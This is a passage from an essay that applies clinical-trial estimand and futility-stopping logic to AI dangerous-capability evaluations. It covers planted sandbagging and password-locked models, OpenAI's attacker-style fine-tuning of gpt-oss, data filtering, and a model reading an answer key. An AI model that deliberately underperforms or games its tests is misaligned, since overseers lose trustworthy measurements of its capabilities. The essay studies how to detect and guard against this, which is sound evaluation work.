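But planted capabilities can be harder to find, particularly when the people who plant them are trying to win a contest. Taylor and colleagues' hiders trained underperformance directly into the model, so it could sandbag without writing out reasoning that might reveal the plan. Most ordinary elicitation failures also involve no concealment. The evaluator may have written a confusing prompt or set too small a token budget, and correcting these can be much easier than unlocking a capability that someone has deliberately hidden.

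Another reason the experiments are less informative about future methods is that a password-locked model already has the ability in its weights, and the right prompt releases it. The any-method estimand also covers performance that exists only in combination with something else, such as a harness that divides an attack among several copies of the model, and no password would reveal that performance in advance. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their kind of fine-tuning does not help estimate gains from tools, harnesses, or very large training runs that teach new skills.

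Fine-tuning on good examples from the same task is the most reliable known way to recover an ability that somebody has trained a model to hide, and a low score from prompting alone is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Whether fine-tuning works as well on natural sandbagging is unknown. A better test would use many models, several independent teams and different ways of hiding abilities. It would include some abilities for which no team has good examples, and some that became hidden by accident, for instance through a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. Each team would report how much it recovered after 10, 100 and 1,000 hours, which would show whether the remaining failures come from a lack of time or from the methods.

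### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Planted capabilities test whether evaluators can recover what they know is there, but developers who publish a model's weights need to know how much capability an attacker could add. In the most thorough published attempt to find out, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI played the attacker against the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

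Further training substantially raised the model's scores on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long-answer questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the modified model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The modified model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's internal biology tests, it scored one point higher than the company's o3 model on one test and lower on the others. The two models scored about the same on average across four tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation.

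In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI also tried other approaches, including imitating a stronger model's successful runs and choosing the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded from these tests that the modified model had not reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

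Small gains from several different approaches are some evidence of a ceiling. But the model often failed by managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon, and a better harness might prevent some of those failures. Wallace and colleagues used simple harnesses and acknowledge that more elaborate ones have helped in other studies. Their training data was also limited and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They say they may have undershot the model's maximum capability for both reasons.

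The hacking result also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles given 367 attempts at each. They think a well-resourced attacker searching publicly available code for flaws could feasibly make that many attempts, but that needing so many would deter an attacker trying to avoid notice on a live system. The same model could therefore be above a 75% threshold for the first attacker and below it for the second.

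### Removing the knowledge before training

Developers can also limit what an attacker can reach by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about biology with potential for misuse, then measured how much of that knowledge others could restore. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and their scores in other subjects did not fall.

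Filtering the training data comes closer to setting an upper limit, because a prompt can't bring out a fact that the model has never learned and can't work out. But an attacker can supply the fact, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking reduced this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning together with information in the prompt. If the attacker has to find the information first, the model may add little.

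The fine-tuning budget was also small. Each run took about 17 hours on two advanced processors, which would cost around $100 at $3 per processor per hour. OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least ten thousand times as much to spend, though on a much larger model. The result is a measured limit for one kind of fine-tuning at roughly $100 a run, on small models and on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

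Partial filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction.

### Testing a claimed ceiling

Evaluators can measure how much particular methods improve a model's performance at a stated cost, and they can sometimes show that the gains from those methods are levelling off. None of these studies establishes an upper limit on what any method could achieve within a realistic attacker's budget. That leaves open whether an experienced team can *predict* such a limit well enough to be useful.

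Researchers could check whether ceilings are reliable by recording how often they are beaten. After testing a model, a team would set a ceiling, a score it was 95% confident nobody would beat within a given cost and period. Other teams, with more time and different methods, would then try to beat it on held-out tasks. METR has already proposed having a second team try to improve on an evaluator's result, but one such attempt shows little about how reliable these predictions are. Over 40 models, well-calibrated teams should see about two of their ceilings beaten. If 15 were beaten, developers would know that such ceilings were far too low and could use the size of the misses to decide how much margin to add.

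Some of the models should contain planted abilities, to check whether a ceiling holds only because every team missed the same ability. Others should be old open-weight models. Teams would predict each old model's ceiling using methods from the year of its release, and researchers could then test the prediction immediately with methods invented since. Anyone who already knows the results of those later methods would have to stay off the predicting teams.

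## When testing may stop under each estimand

Nobody has yet shown that evaluators can reliably predict a model's ceiling, so when its scores stay below the threshold, evaluators have to decide when to stop looking for better elicitation methods. Trial statisticians face a similar decision when a drug seems not to be working. Many trials include an *interim analysis*, a planned look at the data before the trial ends, and allow a *futility stop*, which ends the trial early if it is unlikely to show the effect sought. Whether a trial meets its stopping rule can depend on the estimand.

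### One set of interim data, two decisions

*Conditional power* is the probability that a trial will end with a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about the data still to come. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that stop a trial when conditional power falls below a cut-off, usually 20% or lower.

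Suppose that halfway through a trial, the drug's effect is 2.5 points in patients who stay on it and zero in the 20% who stop. The effect regardless of stopping is then 2.0 points. Suppose the final estimate of either effect will have a standard error of 2.0 points, so the estimate must reach 3.92 points (1.96 × 2.0) to be significant.

If the second half of the trial goes like the first, the expected final estimate for patients who stay on the drug is 2.5. It would have to come out 1.42 points higher by chance to be significant. The patients still to be measured typically shift the final estimate by about 1.41 points, so the probability of a significant result is about 16%. The estimated effect regardless of whether patients stop the drug would have to come out 1.92 points above its expected 2.0, which has a probability of about 9%. A rule that ends the trial when the probability of significance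 is below 10% would therefore continue it for the first estimand and end it for the second, using the same patients and measurements.

The equal standard errors are a simplification. If the analysts used only 80% of the sample to estimate the effect in patients who stay on the drug, the standard error would be about 2.24 and the conditional power about 12%, still above the cut-off.

The general formula is

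conditional power = Φ( ( t·e + (1 − t)·f − 1.96·s ) / ( s·√(1 − t) ) )

Here t is the fraction of the data already collected, e is the effect so far, f is the effect assumed for the remaining data, and s is the final standard error. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

### What the forecast assumes

The example sets f equal to e, which assumes that the current trend will continue. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues advise against relying mainly on this assumption, because early results are erratic. They would set f to the effect the investigators hoped to find. Suppose the investigators designed the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 6.5 points. Conditional power is then about 66% for patients who stay on the drug and 59% for patients whether or not they stop taking it, so the trial continues under both estimands. The two estimands can lead to different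 decisions only when the results are much closer to the cut-off.

The assumption also affects how often a trial misses a useful drug. A trial with 90% power should miss a real effect of the planned size 10% of the time. If its investigators check six times and stop whenever conditional power under the current trend is below 20%, they will miss it about 31% of the time. If they assume the planned effect instead, they will miss it at most 12.5% of the time, however often they check.

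A rule based on the current trend does have the advantage of reaching a 10% boundary sooner when a drug has no effect, according to *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials*. Investigators should therefore tell readers which assumption they made, but they often don't. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for reasons of futility* found that two-thirds of the trials gave no statistical details to support the claim of futility. Eleven trials reported a conditional power, and only two of those reported the assumption about future data behind it.

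LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial that Ortega‐Villa and colleagues describe, shows how a futility stop can go wrong. Its main outcome was the time until a patient's cancer grew or the patient died, as judged by central reviewers. Central judgements were not yet available for everyone at the interim analysis, so the monitoring board used the trial investigators' judgements instead. Conditional power under the current trend was 10%, below the cut-off of 20%, and the trial stopped enrolling patients. About 16 months after the board's recommendation, the final analysis found a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.0435). Conditional power at the interim would have been about 62% if calculated under the originally planned effect.

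In E9(R1) terms, the interim and final analyses used different variables. A later investigation suggested that this difference, chance, and imbalances between the groups may all have contributed to the reversal. Nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Stating the estimand for an interim analysis

If a trial stops at an interim analysis, that analysis becomes the final one, so investigators should state what it estimates. *Investigating estimand considerations in adaptive trials* found that none of the 146 articles it reviewed did so, although 116 described a planned stopping rule. The review recommends stating the estimand for both the interim and final analyses and explaining any difference between them.

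ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline on trials that change as results come in, recommends that investigators fully specify every candidate estimand in advance if they plan to choose between them at an interim analysis, for example by dropping one of two doses. But it gives no specific advice on defining an estimand for the interim analysis itself. E20 was apparently still a draft after ICH's June 2026 assembly, since the Swiss drug regulator's notice about the assembly, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, lists only a different guideline as newly adopted.

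### Why a mistaken stop is worse in a capability evaluation

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes a good futility boundary as one that usually stops a trial when the drug has no effect and rarely stops it when the drug works. A mistaken stop can deprive patients of a useful drug, but they still have existing treatments. If an evaluator stops too early and misses a dangerous capability, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Stopping an evaluation on a low score should therefore require stronger evidence than stopping a trial for futility.

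Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest asking whether a null result is likely and whether it would still be informative. ACTIV-4B, a trial of drugs to prevent blood clots in people with COVID-19, was stopped because it could no longer produce a useful result. Its investigators had expected 4% to 8% of the control group to die or have a serious clot, heart or lung problem, but only five of the first 558 patients across all four groups did. By contrast, a trial of the HIV vaccine AIDSVAX produced a clear null result, with an estimated efficacy of only 6%, which was not distinguishable from zero.

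If a model solves none of 50 tasks because the harness cuts off its instructions, the result provides almost no information about its ability. The same score in a working harness is informative, but how informative depends on the estimand.

### Fixed set: stop at the planned precision

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model can solve at least 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. An evaluator has 100 held-out tasks, drawn at random from tasks of that kind, and a separate set for tuning.

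For the fixed-set estimand, suppose the evaluator lists a standard harness as the only method and wants a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points. A hundred tasks are enough at any success rate. The model solves 30 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 39%, and testing stops. More tasks would narrow the interval, but the success rate with this method is already clearly below the threshold.

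Testing should stop at the planned precision, not at the first favourable result. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 50%, which is also the threshold. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks and calculates the interval once has about a 3% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below the threshold. An evaluator who checks after every 20 tasks, and stops as soon as the upper limit is below 50%, has about an 8% chance of making the same error. Evaluators who want to be able to stop early can plan the checks in advance and use a stricter criterion at each, as clinical trials with several interim analyses do.

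Reaching the planned precision does not guarantee a clear answer. If the model had solved 45 tasks, the interval would have been about 35% to 55%, and the evaluator would have had to report that the test did not show whether the model's success rate with this method was above or below the threshold. A plan can allow for this by including a second, larger batch of tasks to run if the first is inconclusive, with limits that account for analyzing the results twice.

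### Dated: test the inventory, then set an expiry date

For the dated estimand, the evaluator compares the known methods on the tuning tasks and runs the best one on the 100 held-out tasks. The model solves 41, which gives an interval of about 31% to 51% for its true solve rate. The evaluator continues testing because the true rate could be above the threshold.

Running another 15 tasks would do little to separate a safe model from one at the threshold. At a rate of 41%, about 115 tasks in total would bring the upper limit just below 50%, so the model would have to solve no more than six of the new ones. The chance of that is about 58% if its true rate is 41%, but still about 30% if its true rate is 50%. The evaluator would do better to plan a new test large enough to give a clear answer. If the true rate is 41%, a test with about 310 new tasks has a 90% chance of putting the upper limit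 below 50%.

Suppose the evaluator can get 300 new tasks and the model solves 123 of them, which is again 41%, now with an interval of about 35% to 47%. The best method tested so far is below the threshold. But the dated estimand covers every known method, including those on the inventory that nobody has run. The upper limit is only about 3 points below the threshold, so the evaluator has to consider which of the remaining methods could plausibly add that much:

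| Untried method | Evidence | Largest plausible gain | Test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rewording of the prompt | Ten rewordings changed the tuning score by less than a point | 1 point | No |
| Four times the token budget | Each doubling so far has added 5 points | 10 points | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on records of past attacks | None for this model | Unknown | Yes, if the specified attacker could do it |

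The evidence must be about the specific kind of method, because changing the method has raised scores by between a fraction of a point and 37 points. If a method's effect is unknown, that is a reason to run the test.

Under this rule, an evaluator who wants to finish can always call a gain implausible. One safeguard is to write down the largest plausible gain for every method before running any of them, then test a few of the excluded methods, chosen at random. If a rewording that should have added no more than 1 point adds 6, the other exclusions are suspect too.

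Testing more methods also needs a new batch of held-out tasks. If the evaluator sees the 41%, tries a larger budget on the same 300 tasks and reports the higher score, the evaluator has used those tasks to search for the best method, so they are no longer held out.

The evaluator may also have reason to depart from the plan. ICH recommends *non-binding* futility rules, which a monitoring committee can override, because the decision may depend on safety or other data that the rule doesn't include. An evaluator claiming that a model is below the threshold should be free to override the rule only to test for longer than planned. Stopping sooner can make the highest true success rate look lower, because the evaluator may not have reached the best method, while searching for longer can't.

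### When to test again

Once the inventory is finished, the result needs an expiry date. If new methods keep adding about 1 point a month to scores on these tasks, the estimate of 41% would reach 50% after nine months, but its upper limit of 47% would reach 50% after about three. A cautious developer would therefore test again within three months.

Some events should lead to a new test before then:

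- somebody publishes a method that raises a similar model's score by 3 points or more
- the cost of running a method falls enough to bring it within the specified attacker's budget
- the developer gives users new tools or lets them fine-tune the model
- somebody steals the weights
- an investigation of real misuse finds a technique missing from the inventory

The new test can be much smaller than the original. If the developer hasn't changed the model, the old scores still hold for the old methods, and the evaluator can concentrate on methods that have appeared since. The test still needs new held-out tasks, particularly if the developer published the old ones.

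An expiry date also needs a consequence for developers who miss it. The simplest is to treat the model as over the threshold until somebody tests it again. Otherwise a developer could keep relying on an old score by postponing the next test.

### Any method: stop on a success or an argued limit

Now suppose the developer plans to publish the weights and wants the claim to hold for a year. At 1 point a month, new methods will add about 12 points and bring the expected score to 53%. The model might therefore cross the threshold within the year, although no known method takes it there today.

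More tasks can't settle what the score will be at the end of the year. With 10,000 tasks, the interval around 41% would shrink to about 40% to 42%, and the forecast would be 52% to 54% if the gain were exactly 12 points. But the gain is uncertain. If it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 20 points, the year-end score could be from 45% to 61%, and the extra tasks provide no information about the size of the gain.

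Testing can stop if a method within the limits takes the model over the threshold. If the model solves 60 of 100 new held-out tasks using a particular harness, with an interval of about 50.4% to 70%, evaluators don't need to look for a better harness. The developer might reasonably add safeguards on weaker evidence, such as 52 of 100, if delaying them would be dangerous.

It can also stop if the evaluator can argue for an upper limit, with a margin in case the argument is wrong. In symbols, the evaluator needs

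U + G + M < T

where U is the upper limit for the best known method, G is the largest gain that later methods could plausibly bring, M is the margin and T is the threshold. Suppose a different model solves 8 of 100 tasks, with an interval of about 3% to 13%. If later methods could add up to 20 points and the evaluator wants a margin of 10, the total is 43%, and testing can stop. For the model at 41%, U is 47%. Adding even the expected gain of 12 points, with no margin at all, gives 59%.

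Failed elicitation attempts alone never justify stopping, because other methods remain untried. A run of failures can support an upper limit on the model's capability if the evaluator explains why the untried methods should resemble the ones that failed. Without that explanation, additional failures do not strengthen the case for stopping.

| Estimand | Result | Rule for stopping | Decision in the example |
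|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set | 30% (21% to 39%) | The test reaches its planned precision | Stop |
| Dated | 41% (31% to 51%) | A known method crosses the threshold, or the tested methods are clearly below it and no untried one could plausibly close the gap | Continue, then set an expiry date |
| Any-method | 41% now, about 53% expected within a year | A method crosses the threshold, or an argued limit plus a margin is below it | Stays open |

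### Recording why testing stopped

*Clinical trials with interim analyses* (2024) includes a model report of a futility stop, based on a simulated trial. It gives the planned timing of the analysis (after 129 events), the boundary (a hazard ratio of 1, meaning no difference between the groups) and the data cutoff date. The analysts found a hazard ratio of 1.07 from 132 events, slightly in favour of the control group. An independent committee recommended stopping and the sponsor agreed, so the interim analysis became the confirmatory one.

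An evaluator could report the 300-task result in the same way:

> We planned to stop testing when the upper limit for the best known method was below 50% and no untried method could plausibly add enough to reach 50%. Known methods were those known by 1 March. The best of 14 methods solved 123 of 300 held-out tasks (41%, 95% interval 35% to 47%). A larger token budget, tested last, raised the tuning score by less than a point. We did not test fine-tuning, because the specified attacker does not have the weights. The result expires on 1 June.

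With this record, a critic can dispute the stop without repeating the whole evaluation.

### Stopping by assuming that the capability is present

A developer can also stop testing without an answer, by assuming the model has the capability and adding the safeguards. This is sensible when the safeguards cost less than further testing, or when testing can't resolve the estimand. The developer in the example can't rule out a gain of 9 points within the year, so it could treat the model as over the threshold.

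OpenAI has made several precautionary "High" classifications. In February 2026, for example, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the model's system card. Such a classification determines which safeguards the model needs at that level, without anyone having to show that the model can do what the threshold describes.

But it leaves open whether a model has reached the next level. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is above "High", and in August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level on 1 September.

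A developer may be unable to rule out a capability for different reasons. The best known method may score 41% with an interval that includes the 50% threshold, in which case a few hundred more tasks could show whether the method falls below it. Or the method may score clearly below the threshold but be likely to improve, in which case more tasks will not help. Or the evaluators may have tried only a bare prompt. A developer that says it cannot rule out a capability should therefore state which estimand is unresolved and what evidence would resolve it.

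Precaution also has drawbacks. Safeguards can block legitimate work, such as a security engineer testing their own company's network. And if the developer stops testing without an estimate of this year's model, it can't tell whether next year's model is slightly or vastly more capable. One compromise is to add the safeguards immediately and continue testing at a slower pace.

Assuming the capability is present also works only if the developer acts on that assumption. A developer that declares it can't rule out a capability, then releases the model with its usual safeguards, has neither measured the risk nor reduced it. At the highest thresholds, adequate safeguards may not exist yet, so acting on the assumption could mean withholding the model. The developer would then give up much more by taking precautions, which gives it a stronger reason to go back to testing.

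If the developer later wants to remove the safeguards, it needs evidence that would have justified leaving them out originally. If it runs the model on its own servers, that evidence could be a dated score well below the threshold, with an expiry date. If it has published the weights, the evidence would have to be an argued limit on the model's capability.

### Changing the estimand after seeing results

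Suppose the developer planned to estimate performance under the best known method, and the model scored 52%. The developer then decides its standard harness is more representative and reports the model's score under that harness, 30%. Both scores are correct, and there may be a good argument for the standard harness. But readers who see only the 30% will think the developer set out to measure it, when the developer chose it knowing the 52% was over the threshold.

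ICH says investigators should usually record a change of estimand in a protocol amendment. In the final report, they should also mark each analysis as planned in advance, added while the trial was blinded, or done after the results were known. Blinding means that the people running the trial don't know which patients received which treatment, so they can't choose an analysis to suit the result. In a capability evaluation, the nearest counterpart to an analysis added during blinding is a change made before anyone has seen a held-out score.

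An amendment should state the old and new estimands, the date and reason for the change, and which scores people had seen by then. It should also give the results under both, if both exist. A developer that moves from the best known method to the standard harness would then have to publish the 52% score as well as the 30%.

Some changes to the estimand are reasonable. For example, evaluators may find that the model is reading the answer key and have no planned strategy for handling this. ICH says that investigators who face an unforeseen intercurrent event should discuss how it affects the estimand as well as the analysis. If the evaluators repair the tasks and run them again, they are now estimating what the model can do without the exploit, and they should state this in the amendment.

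Other changes to the estimand are easy to miss. Suppose the evaluator fixed the inventory on 1 March and somebody publishes a better harness on 10 March. Moving the inventory date to 10 March changes the estimand, even if the evaluator thinks of this as using the latest tools. Leaving the harness out does not, because nobody outside its author's circle knew the method on 1 March. Raising the token limit, dropping a group of difficult tasks or redefining the attacker as a novice also changes the estimand.

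A developer can avoid many amendments by planning for likely changes. It might decide in advance that if the best prompt-based method scores above 40%, the evaluators will then fine-tune the model. This follows E20's advice to specify every candidate before the interim analysis, so the evaluators don't have to define a new estimand after an uncomfortable result.

Controlling who sees the interim scores also helps. ICH recommends that an independent committee review a clinical trial's interim results, because investigators and patients who learn of poor early results may behave differently. An engineer who hears that the model is one point below the threshold may similarly lose interest in finding a better prompt. Someone outside the team that wants to release the model could keep the held-out results from the engineers until the prompt search is over.

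The rule should apply to regulators too. Fletcher and colleagues complain about drug regulators who ask for a new estimand after the results are available. An AI regulator might have a good reason to do the same, such as a new kind of attack appearing during its review. It should then record the change and explain why the original estimand no longer suits the decision.

### Reporting two estimands together

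Often the best solution is to report more than one estimand from the start. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that investigators may define more than one for the same outcome. The evaluator in the example could report:

| Estimand | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Dated (primary) | 41% (31% to 51%) | Deciding on safeguards now |
| Fixed-set (secondary) | 30% (21% to 39%) | Comparing this model with earlier ones in the same harness |

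The evaluator should not average the two scores into 35.5%, because neither method scored that. The 11-point gap is an estimate of how much the better method adds. Because both methods ran on the same 100 tasks, the overlap between their intervals doesn't mean they might be equally good. If the better method solved all 30 tasks that the standard harness solved and 11 more, the interval for the gap would be about 5 to 17 points.

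Each estimand needs its own full definition. Fletcher and colleagues report that statisticians disagree about when an extra result is a *supplementary analysis*, meant to help readers understand the main one, and when it addresses a separate question with its own estimand. If an evaluator mentions "additional results with a standard harness", readers can't tell which of the two is meant. The report is clearer if it names the second estimand and gives its tasks, method, scoring and strategies for intercurrent events in the same detail as the first.

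ICH warns that a trial suitable for one estimand may be unsuitable for another. In the example, a hundred tasks were enough for the fixed-set estimand but too few for the dated one, so an evaluator who wants both should plan for as many tasks as the dated one needs. The evaluator will also need separate tuning tasks, which only the dated estimand requires.

The developer should decide in advance which result determines the safeguards. ICH asks investigators who test several estimands to address *multiplicity*, the increased chance that at least one finding will be false. If a developer could avoid safeguards by scoring below the threshold on *either* estimand, it would have two chances to get a misleadingly low score. If it must score below the threshold on *both*, the second test gives it no extra chance to avoid them. In practice, the dated result will usually determine the safeguards,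 because the best known method should do at least as well as the standard harness under the same cost limit.

An evaluator who also wants to cover later methods can add the forecast of 53%, but should report it separately from the measured scores and state the assumed gain of 12 points beside it. Readers who expect a gain of only 5 points can then use 46% instead, and those who reject the forecast can still use the 41%.
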